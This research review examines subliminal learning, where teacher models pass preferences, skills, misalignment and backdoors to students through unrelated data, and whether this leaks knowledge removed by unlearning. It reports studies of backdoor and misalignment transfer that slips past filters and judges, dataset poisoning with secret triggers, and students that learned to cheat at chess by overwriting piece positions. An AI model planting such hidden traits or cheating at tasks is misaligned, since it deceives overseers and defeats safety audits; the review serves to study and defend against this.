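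The experiment also works with other animals and with trees. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in the journal version, the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time. A control student, trained on output from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself explain the change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher that preferred cats. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for the control.

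Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, and the student still became misaligned. Students also became misaligned when they were trained on such a teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment. Students trained in the same way on data from aligned teachers stayed aligned. In a similar experiment with numbers, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classed 29.55% of one student's valid answers as misaligned.

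Poor filtering does not seem to explain the transfer. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, put the data in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. If certain numbers were simply associated with owls, shuffling them should have made little difference.

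The effect is also easy to weaken. Cloud and colleagues could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a preference fades or disappears when the student's standing instructions change between training and testing. The strength of the effect also depends on the type of transfer data. Li and colleagues' student chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions. The medical answers are closer to what a developer would use, and the rate they produced was still about ten times the unbiased rate.

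Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Differences in how the two models split text into tokens cannot be the whole reason, because Cloud and colleagues report in the discussion of their post that transfer also failed among GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which all use the same tokenizer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The original results were strong evidence that transfer depends on a shared starting point, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since reported transfer without shared starting weights.

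### Learning digits without seeing one

Acquiring a preference for owls is very different from acquiring knowledge of pathogens, because the student already knows what an owl is and only has to favour it. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the student gains an ability it did not have, which is closer to the unlearning problem.

The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change anyway, because the network computes them from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It never receives a picture of a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classifies digits far better than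 chance.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with several variations. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, training only the extra outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, training only the hidden layers | 73.11% |

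The last two rows show that the ability passes through the hidden layers. The weights that turn the student's hidden layers into digit outputs can stay at their random starting values and still give sensible answers, because the teacher's output weights started at the same values when it learned to classify digits. A student with different random weights lacks this match.

The size of the effect varies widely between runs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran a version with three extra outputs 100 times, each with a different random seed. The students averaged 55.28%, but individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

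Language models can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to general instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

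The original model could already count letters a little, so they also tried a skill that was new to it, predicting the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network from its four inputs. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct answers. Its student, trained on word lists and general answers with all digits removed, reached 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to examples of the task. The skill transferred only with soft labels. A student trained on the teacher's sampled words learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions accounted for none of the variation.

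Nobody knows how detailed the transferred knowledge can be. A reader of Cloud and colleagues' post asked whether a student could acquire an invented constant with a couple of hundred digits, and guessed not. The team replied that a password of arbitrary length would be unlikely to transfer. Much hazardous knowledge consists of specific facts and quantities, which are more like a password than a preference. The digit and letter-counting results are therefore stronger evidence that general skills could transfer than that a particular recipe could.

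### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student that imitates a teacher on any data cannot move away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short version of the argument that needs only a little algebra.

Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on the transfer data, the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each weight. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd.

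The student trains to close that gap. If its loss is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

student's step = η · JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with d, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. A positive total means that they point in broadly the same direction. Here the total is

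d · (η · JᵀJd) = η · |Jd|²

where |Jd| is the length of Jd. A squared length is never negative.

Take a network with two weights and one output. Suppose the teacher moved by d = (0.1, 0.2) and J = (1, −0.2). Then

Jd = 1 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06

With η = 1, the student's step is 0.06 × (1, −0.2) = (0.06, −0.012). Its inner product with d is 0.006 − 0.0024 = 0.0036, which is 0.06². The step reduces the student's distance from the teacher's weights from about 0.224 to about 0.216.

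The student inherits the trait because d comes from the teacher's training. If the teacher took one gradient step on its training loss, d points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest, and any small step with a positive inner product with d also reduces it. In the digit experiment, that loss measures mistakes on digits, so the student gets better at digits by matching meaningless outputs on noise. The transfer data affect only J, which determines how much the student improves.

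With soft labels and KL divergence, an extra weighting appears between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still cannot be negative. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, used this calculation to predict how well a student would learn to classify digits. Before training the student, he measured the angle between its first step and the teacher's move. The closer the two directions were, the better the student later performed (rank correlation about 0.95).

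The guarantee is weak because it rules out a negative value but allows zero. If the transfer data contain no information about the teacher's move, Jd is zero and the student learns nothing. A reader objected to Cloud and colleagues that the theorem therefore leaves open the natural guess that training on unrelated outputs has almost no effect on the trait. One of them replied that ruling out movement in the wrong direction is still informative, but agreed that the theorem alone would not have led him to predict the experimental results.

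Zhang and Chen found ordinary networks in which Jd seemed nearly useless. They trained a model on digits and pictures of clothing, then made a teacher from it by swapping the labels for trousers and sandals. They trained a student, starting from the original model, to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a very narrow network, the student picked up about 41% as much of the swap as the teacher had. Wider networks of the same kind passed on less, and two small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost none. The extra outputs in the original digit experiment, which researchers can test on as much noise as they like, are an unusually good way to reveal what a teacher has learned.

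In the example with two weights, the teacher raised its second weight by 0.2, but the student lowered its own by 0.012. If that weight held the removed knowledge, the student would have moved slightly away from the teacher on that knowledge, even though it moved closer to the teacher overall. The theorem covers the teacher's change as a whole, and a particular piece of knowledge may be a small part of that change.

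### Where the argument fails for different starting weights

Now give the student different starting weights, and call its Jacobian K. The gap between the two models' outputs includes the difference between two unrelated random networks, which has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Even if that difference happened to be zero on the transfer data, the student's step would be η · KᵀJd, and its inner product with d would be

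η · (Kd) · (Jd)

The inner product is a product of two different quantities, so it can have either sign. If K = (0.2, −0.5) and everything else stays the same, Kd is −0.08 and the inner product is −0.08 × 0.06 = −0.0048, which means the student has moved against the teacher's direction. Another random draw could give a positive result, and there is no reason to expect one sign more than the other.

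Even a positive result would mean little if the student and teacher started from different random weights. The hundredth weight would serve a different function in each network, so changing the student's weight the way the teacher's changed would not necessarily produce the same ability. Li and colleagues tracked the direction of the student's updates during the digit experiment. The updates usually improved digit classification slightly when the networks shared starting weights, but their average effect stayed close to zero when the starting weights differed.

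This argument fails for models with different starting weights, which removes one reason to expect transfer between them but does not rule it out. Behrens and Zdeborová showed with a linear classifier that soft labels can reveal memorised facts without relying on the starting weights.

### From one step to a full training run

In their replies to readers, Cloud and colleagues say the theorem assumes that the teacher and the student each take a single small step, that the student learns from the teacher's full outputs, and that nobody filters those outputs. Their language experiments don't meet most of these conditions, because the students trained for many steps on sampled and filtered text. In the main owl experiment, the teacher's weights did not change, because its preference came from an instruction.

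Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for that last case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. Instructions that no such vector could approximate did not transfer.

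Long training breaks two of the theorem's conditions. The teacher moves far from its starting weights, so Jd becomes a poor estimate of how its outputs changed. J also changes after the student's first step, so the calculation for that step does not guarantee anything about the second. Zhang and Chen varied how far the teacher moved in the digit experiment. The student's accuracy rose at first as the teacher learned more, then fell when the teacher had moved too far.

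The optimiser matters even on the first step. Developers usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Its first step changes every weight by about the same amount. In the example above, with a learning rate of 0.01, that step would be (0.01, −0.01). Its inner product with d is 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001, so the student would move against the teacher's direction even though the two share starting weights.

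In practice, imitating a teacher on unrelated data often still moves the student toward the teacher's abilities. Kitkana and Arora trained with Adam for about 300 steps and compared each step's imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no shared direction. But they agreed slightly on about 78% of steps, and these small overlaps added up to nearly all of the student's ability to classify digits. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

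Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. They split the student's movement over many steps into one part that always helps and two that can point in any direction, and argue that those two roughly cancel over time. The argument assumes that J changes slowly, which is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run than for pretraining.

Liu and colleagues state the condition for language models more cautiously. The student drifts towards the trait if the signal it accumulates from the teacher's data exceeds everything else that moves it towards or away from that trait. They scored each training example by how much more likely the biased instruction made it. The correlation between this score and the student's movement was 0.05 to 0.27 for single examples and single steps, and 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 steps. Some of the increase probably comes from averaging, since the longer test compared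 ten groups of examples, but the increase also fits a weak signal that builds up.

It is less clear which kinds of training allow this build-up in language models. Blank and colleagues saw preferences transfer only with Adam-like optimisers and low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. They saw no transfer with full fine-tuning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that neither an Adam-like optimiser nor low-rank training is necessary, so training all of a student's weights is not a safeguard by itself.

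Soft labels probably make the problem worse. Dubiński and colleagues could pass on skill at predicting the random network only with soft labels, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes the teacher's full probabilities as a richer channel for hidden transfer than its sampled text. Lee and colleagues trained the students of their unlearned teachers on full probabilities.

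### Students of an unlearned teacher

None of these subliminal learning experiments used an unlearned teacher, so what follows is an inference from the theorem and the digit results. Pretraining took the unlearned teacher from random weights to the reference model, which has the unwanted knowledge, and unlearning then added a smaller change that suppresses that knowledge. The direction in which training pulls a student depends on where it starts along this path.

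| Student's starting weights | Teacher's move from that point | Direction of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's original random weights | Pretraining and unlearning | The knowledge and its suppression |
| A checkpoint from before the teacher learned the subject | Later training and unlearning | The knowledge and its suppression |
| The reference model | Unlearning only | The suppression; the student already has the knowledge |
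| Independent random weights | No common starting point | None that the theorem predicts |

Starting a student from an early checkpoint could easily give a developer false confidence. Suppose a company starts the student from a copy of a model that it saved before adding biology papers to the training data. The teacher descends from the same copy, so imitating it could pull the student towards what the teacher learned later, even though the copy's weights contain no hazardous biology.

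Unlearning may do little to prevent subliminal transfer. A well-made unlearned teacher gives almost the same labels as the reference model on unrelated text. If the transfer data contain only such text, the unlearned teacher would probably pass on whatever the reference model would.

Including the removed subject in the transfer data may not help either. If the student and teacher share a starting point, the student might copy the suppression along with the knowledge underneath. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues makes this more plausible. They taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the model generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. Suppression is a similar conditional behaviour, in which the model responds normally until a certain subject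 comes up.

The case in the first row of the table can happen by accident, because developers often reuse a random seed so that they can repeat a run. A student trained with the same architecture, code and seed as the reference model starts from the same weights as the reference model did. The student has no knowledge at the start, but its weights are not independent of the teacher's.

The digit experiment tests this situation directly. The student began from the teacher's original random weights, and the teacher learned everything it knew from that point. In Li and colleagues' version, the result was 75.16% when the student reused those weights and 9.52% when it didn't. However, these networks are tiny. Kitkana and Arora's has about 270,000 weights, and its teacher trained for only five passes through the data. A language model moves much further from its random weights during pretraining,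 and Zhang and Chen's results suggest that the pull weakens as that distance grows.

A smaller student should be at less risk from a reused seed, because its weight matrices have different shapes and the same random numbers land in different places. For a student of the same size, the developer can draw new weights from a new seed and compare them with the reference model's original weights before training starts. If those original weights are gone, the developer can recreate them from a record of the reference model's seed and initialisation code.

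## Whether different starting weights block hidden transfer

New random starting weights protect a student only if subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share starting weights. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee relies on this assumption to reconcile two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict: subliminal learning occurs, and fresh students resist relearning. He argues that both can be true because a fresh student shares no starting weights with its teacher.

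Different starting weights do not always block hidden transfer. Several groups have since passed traits between such models. But most of their students had finished pretraining before they were trained on the teacher's outputs, so it is still unclear what a student with randomly initialized weights would inherit.

### Tests that found little or no transfer

The first experiments supported Lee. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

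Dubiński and colleagues later found the same for a skill, counting letters. They trained a student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano, on answers from their letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model. The student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for the original Nemotron. Nemotron can learn to count letters, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. But the test had 11 equally common answers, so Nemotron started out no better than guessing, while the Qwen student started at 27.3%. Some of the difference between the two students may therefore come from Nemotron having no existing skill to strengthen.

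Blank and colleagues looked for a shared signal in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from another developer. They extracted a steering vector from each model for each of ten traits. They then tested whether adding the vector to that model helped it predict text that one of the two models had written when instructed to show the trait. Each model's vectors usually made its own text easier to predict. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict and had no effect on Qwen's ordinary prose.

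This fits Lee's premise. The test shows that one model's vector does not help that model predict the other's numbers, but this is weaker evidence than a failed attempt at distillation, because Blank and colleagues did not train a student on the other model's text in this test.

A third result suggests why shared weights might matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that preferences transferred much more strongly when random noise was added to every layer of a model and the same noisy copy was used as both teacher and student. If subliminal learning depends on accidental connections in the weights, the noise would strengthen transfer by creating more of them, and a student with different weights would have different connections.

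### Traits that pass through ordinary text

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with short answers to everyday requests. They told a teacher to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to be concise. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, or in which another model detected any warmth towards it.

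The preferences still crossed between model families, but their strength varied among three students trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3. Qwen3-14B showed the preference for Reagan in 96% of tests and a preference for Catholicism in 12%. The rates were 74% and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6% and 38% for Gemma 4 12B. Students trained on answers from a neutral teacher scored zero.

Further filtering did little to reduce the transfer, and even a judge given the target and the method flagged less than 6% of the remaining answers. Paraphrasing every answer with another model worked better in some cases. It cut one student's preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but it did not reduce the same student's preference for the United Kingdom.

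This text may be related to the trait after all. The teacher that loved the United Kingdom included "bin liners", a British term, in its answer about what people forget when planning a party. The judge caught that answer but may have missed subtler ones. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) report that follow-up work found traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all these models learned similar associations between wording and topics in pretraining, which would let them pick up the same hints.

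If so, this kind of transfer is close to the leaks from neighbouring text described earlier, and independent starting weights do not protect against it. A fresh student would first have to learn that bin liners are British, but ordinary transfer data would teach it that.

Choosing data can also carry a trait, even if the teacher writes none of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They score each pair by how far an instruction s shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer:

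score = ln[P(preferred | s) / P(rejected | s)] − ln[P(preferred) / P(rejected)]

Suppose the teacher is normally twice as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one, and an instruction to love owls makes it three times as likely. The pair's score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the student the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that these effects transfer to different student models, unlike those in the original number experiments. A developer who uses an unlearned teacher to select transfer data might therefore pass something on to the student through the selection, though nobody has tested this with removed knowledge.

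### Hidden transfer between separately trained models

Natural text can contain hints that any model could learn from. Number lists have much less room for such hints, but they can also carry a trait between different models. Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer of this kind, and Tang, Anand and Paulo tested it most thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

Tang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies like this. Some versions differ only in the order of their training data, and others were supposed to differ in their starting weights. They found that the published versions did not use different seeds for those weights, so they retrained two models. A developer who trusts a label instead of comparing the weights could also wrongly assume that two models started from different weights.

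For the main test, they fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, collected number lists from them, and trained students under many settings. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column covers only those students, so the typical gain across all runs would be smaller.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
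|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
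| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

Chance does not explain the smaller effects. Among Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. In a simulation of no real effect, the count stayed below 586 about 95% of the time. Most gains were small, but the largest was 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Training barely affected the OLMo students' language ability.

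The table only partly supports Lee. Using the same model makes transfer much stronger, but sharing starting weights alone has much less effect. Transfer between two OLMo models that shared only their starting weights was about as strong as transfer between two that shared nothing.

Results with soft labels weaken his premise further. In this version, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and they screened out any that mentioned the animal. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In 13 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from a teacher made from a different base model than from one made from its own. In five of those 13, the teacher made from the different base model had the weaker preference.

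Transfer also depended on direction. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Therefore, even if a test finds that one model does not influence another, the second may still influence the first.

Lee and colleagues trained their students on soft labels, so these results are more relevant. The results show that different starting weights do not reliably prevent hidden transfer between pretrained models.

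### What might carry the signal

Whether different starting weights protect a student from hidden transfer depends on how the trait passes from teacher to student. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right, since lists of numbers and the teacher's full output probabilities give a student very different information.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used a version of the digit experiment to test which weights have to match. Students with new random hidden layers, or even a different architecture, could still learn to classify digits if their output weights matched the teacher's. When the researchers redrew the digit output weights, accuracy stayed at chance. A fresh student matches the teacher in neither its hidden layers nor its outputs, so this account predicts no transfer at first. But the protection may not last in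 a language model. Distillation did not train the digit outputs in the experiment, but a language model uses one output layer for every token, so distillation could gradually make the student's layer compatible with the teacher's.

Another explanation concerns divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving those positions out of training removes most of the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). That locates the signal but does not explain how a few unusual numbers make a student love owls. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that a model links certain numbers to "owl", so that making either more likely also makes the other more likely. Blank and colleagues point to evidence that transfer continues without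 the linked numbers, so such links cannot be the whole explanation. A fresh student starts without these links and would probably form different ones. With soft labels, however, it might copy the teacher's links, because they affect the probabilities that the student is trained to match.

The steering-vector account gives the clearest reason for transfer to fail. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has some effects that any model would share, such as more talk of owls, and others specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtered number lists contain only the model-specific effects, so a student with different internal representations, including a fresh student, should not recover the trait. But the account does not explain everything that transfers. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector for their task of predicting a random neural network,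 and it did as well as the subliminally trained student on whole-number inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's predictions accounted for only 11% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 29% for the student's.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank training (LoRA), which most of these experiments used. The rank sets how freely training can change the weights. In the paper's experiments, transfer was strongest at a moderate rank and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. If this explanation is right, a fresh student would be safe, because all its weights are trained.

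Feng and colleagues dispute this. After tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, they found that transfer fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists, a student at the lowest rank named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But more unique data strengthened transfer, and with enough of it, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. A fresh student trains on far more unique text than any student in these experiments, so training all its weights may not prevent transfer.

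In some models, the frequency of each number can carry the signal. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in 10,000 answers from a biased teacher, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompt, but they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so frequencies may matter less in those models. A student can learn these frequencies from any starting weights, but a fresh student would acquire the preference only if it also came to associate the numbers with the animal.

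With soft labels, transfer may have a more ordinary explanation. A teacher with a preference for bears gives bear-related words extra probability even in passages unrelated to animals. Tang and colleagues found such words among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than 100 times as often as among the original model's. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear, while almost none remained between a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student.

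This last explanation is the most worrying for a fresh student because it needs no accidental match between the two models. The trait is in the labels, and the student is trained only to reproduce them. The same could happen with a removed subject if the unlearned teacher still gives words from that subject some probability in unrelated text. The leak would then resemble the one in the data-centre example, but spread thinly over the whole dataset.

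### Students that have barely begun training

Every student in Tang and colleagues' main table had already been pretrained and encoded a good deal of information about animals. To see when a student becomes susceptible, the researchers also trained students from Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining.

With soft labels, students started from copies saved after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps acquired almost none of the preference from late teachers, even though those teachers had the stronger preferences. Yet teachers made from the same 2,000-step copies could already influence late students. This pattern appeared in all 33 sets of comparisons. Students became able to acquire the preference between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. With number lists, transfer stayed weak until much later in training and then rose sharply.

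For number lists, Tang and colleagues could describe most of the variation with a simple product:

transfer ≈ teacher's ability to transmit × student's ability to acquire

They added a correction for pairs of copies saved close together. If the same relation held for a fresh student, the second factor would start near zero, so even a strongly biased teacher would have little effect at first. The student would become more susceptible as it learned.

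A student distilled from scratch therefore gets only temporary protection. It passes through the early stage quickly, then spends most of its training imitating the same teacher. Pythia models trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so 4,000 steps is about 8 billion tokens. Google distilled Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many. Lee and colleagues' English–Korean students trained on about 2 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 Pythia steps, and may have resisted hidden transfer partly because their training ended so early. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and data, and soft labels could bring a student to the susceptible stage sooner.

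Distillation from scratch also differs from anything Tang and colleagues tested. Their late students had learned language from human text before they were trained on the teacher's outputs. A fresh student learns language from the teacher's probabilities, so it could acquire more of the teacher's associations, which might make it easier to influence. But it also has so much else to learn that a faint signal could be lost. Only an experiment with fresh students could show which effect is stronger.

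### Whether knowledge travels like a preference

Most of these experiments used preferences, which may be unusually easy to transfer. Lecture notes from MIT describe subliminal effects as bringing out tendencies a model already had rather than giving it entirely new information. The reader of Cloud and colleagues' post who doubted that an invented constant would transfer gave a similar reason. Fine-tuning pushes a model in some direction, and unrelated outputs might roughly reveal that direction. This could be enough to change a student's tendencies but not to teach it something new.

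Dubiński and colleagues' random-network task is the best evidence against a strict version of this view. Before training, the original model gave an answer in the required format only 0.1% of the time. The student kept some of its new ability even when the researchers wrote the inputs as English words. It accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers, compared with 49% for the teacher. Results with two other random networks were similar but weaker.

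Backdoors are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, so the student must learn both an action and when to perform it. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The behaviour was fairly general, appearing for 20.2% of prompts with names that the teacher had never been trained on, almost as often as for familiar names. Transfer was much harder with hard labels, which required 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as soft labels. French first appeared after about 3.4 million. A forum post, *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, investigates backdoor transfer with a secret phrase as the trigger, because an attacker could use it to poison a harmless-looking dataset. It builds on the original method, in which the student is a copy of the base model, so it does not address independent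 starting weights.

More complicated behaviour can pass through numbers too. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students were trained on soft labels and had the same base model as the teacher. Since the original model sometimes tried to cheat, the training may have strengthened an existing tendency rather than taught a new skill.

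Draganov and colleagues transferred a backdoor between model families using ordinary text. They trained students on data meant to produce a preference for Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and all four students favoured Catholicism more often with the trigger than without it. The reverse, a preference for Reagan triggered by Catholicism, worked much less well. The experiment shows that a conditional behaviour can pass between different models, but the text may have contained readable hints about both subjects.

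Hidden transfer can lose detail. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teachers named cats in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The students had picked up the topic but mostly missed the attitude. Attitude did transfer for the colour crimson, so detail is not always lost. But a fact about a pathogen depends on how several things are related, and a signal that can lose the difference between love and hate seems unlikely to preserve those relationships.

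The evidence that knowledge can transfer comes almost entirely from students that shared the teacher's base model. The letter-counting test with Nemotron is the only clear attempt to pass a skill through unrelated data to a different model, and it failed. That makes it less likely that a fresh student would acquire detailed knowledge this way, but one failed test does not rule it out.

### The missing test with an unlearned teacher

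As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test subliminal learning with an unlearned teacher. All the teachers described here openly showed the trait the researchers were looking for. In an unlearned teacher, the capability is hidden, and unlearning may have changed the teacher's outputs on unrelated data in ways that weaken the signal or leave it intact.

Lee and colleagues' six comparisons provide some indirect evidence. Half of the language students' transfer data was English, and the teacher's weights presumably still held knowledge of Korean. If the English labels had passed on much of that knowledge, the students should have relearned Korean quickly, but they did not. This gives some support to Lee's position, even though his premise is too strong. However, the other half of the data was Korean text that trained the students to match the teacher's poor predictions, which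 could have masked or counteracted a weak signal from the English half.

A direct test would use only English transfer data. Researchers could give two students the same fresh weights, then distil one from the unlearned teacher and the other from the English-only oracle. If the first student relearned Korean faster, the advantage would have come through the teacher's English labels, since the oracle has no Korean to pass on. A third student, starting from the reference model's original random weights, would show whether the test can detect hidden transfer where theory most strongly predicts it. Distillation would need to run well beyond 2 billion tokens, because Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter run could end before the students become susceptible.

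## Which removal claims survive distillation

An evaluator could certify that an unlearned teacher is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without certain data, that it scores no better than chance on hazardous questions, or that it resists a relearning attack. The first claim is a statistical guarantee, which a student can inherit in full if distillation does not reintroduce the deleted data. The student inherits the test score only approximately, and it does not inherit resistance to relearning.

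### A guarantee about deleted data

The statistical guarantee is the (ε, δ) condition defined earlier for deleted records. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) were among the first to apply it to removal, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They adapted it from differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect a model.

The guarantee survives distillation, and the proof is short. Let T be the certified teacher and R a model retrained without the deleted records. For every set A of possible weights,

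Pr[T ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ A] + δ

Let F be the distillation procedure, which turns a teacher into a student. Fix its random choices in advance, such as the student's starting weights and the order of the transfer data, so that each teacher leads to exactly one student. Now take any set B of possible students, for example those that answer a certain question correctly, and let A be the set of all teachers whose students fall in B. Then

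Pr[F(T) ∈ B] = Pr[T ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ A] + δ = e^ε · Pr[F(R) ∈ B] + δ

The inequality still holds after averaging over F's random choices, and swapping T and R proves the other direction. The student's guarantee therefore has the same ε and δ as its teacher's.

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, and the retrained model's student has a 2% chance of passing some test on the deleted records. The chance for the certified teacher's student is then at most e^0.1 × 0.02 + 0.00001, or about 2.21%. By the reverse inequality, it is at least about 1.81%.

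The test can be anything an evaluator might do to the student, even a relearning attack that uses the deleted records, because both students undergo the same attack. The proof doesn't depend on how knowledge passes from teacher to student, so it covers subliminal learning as well as leaks through labels. The guarantee also holds for a student that starts from the certified teacher's weights or from a pruned copy of them.

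### How deleted data can get back in

The proof compares two students made by the same procedure. If the transfer data contain the deleted records, the inequality still holds, but both students have trained on those records, so the inequality no longer shows that either student lacks the data. Developers could easily make this mistake, because they may distil on the original pretraining data, as Lee and colleagues did. A developer who has a list of the deleted records can remove them from the transfer data before distilling.

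The same problem arises when the student's starting weights come from a model that trained on the records. This could be the reference model or another company's model that trained on the same web pages. A second teacher can also reintroduce the records, as can using the original model to choose the transfer data.

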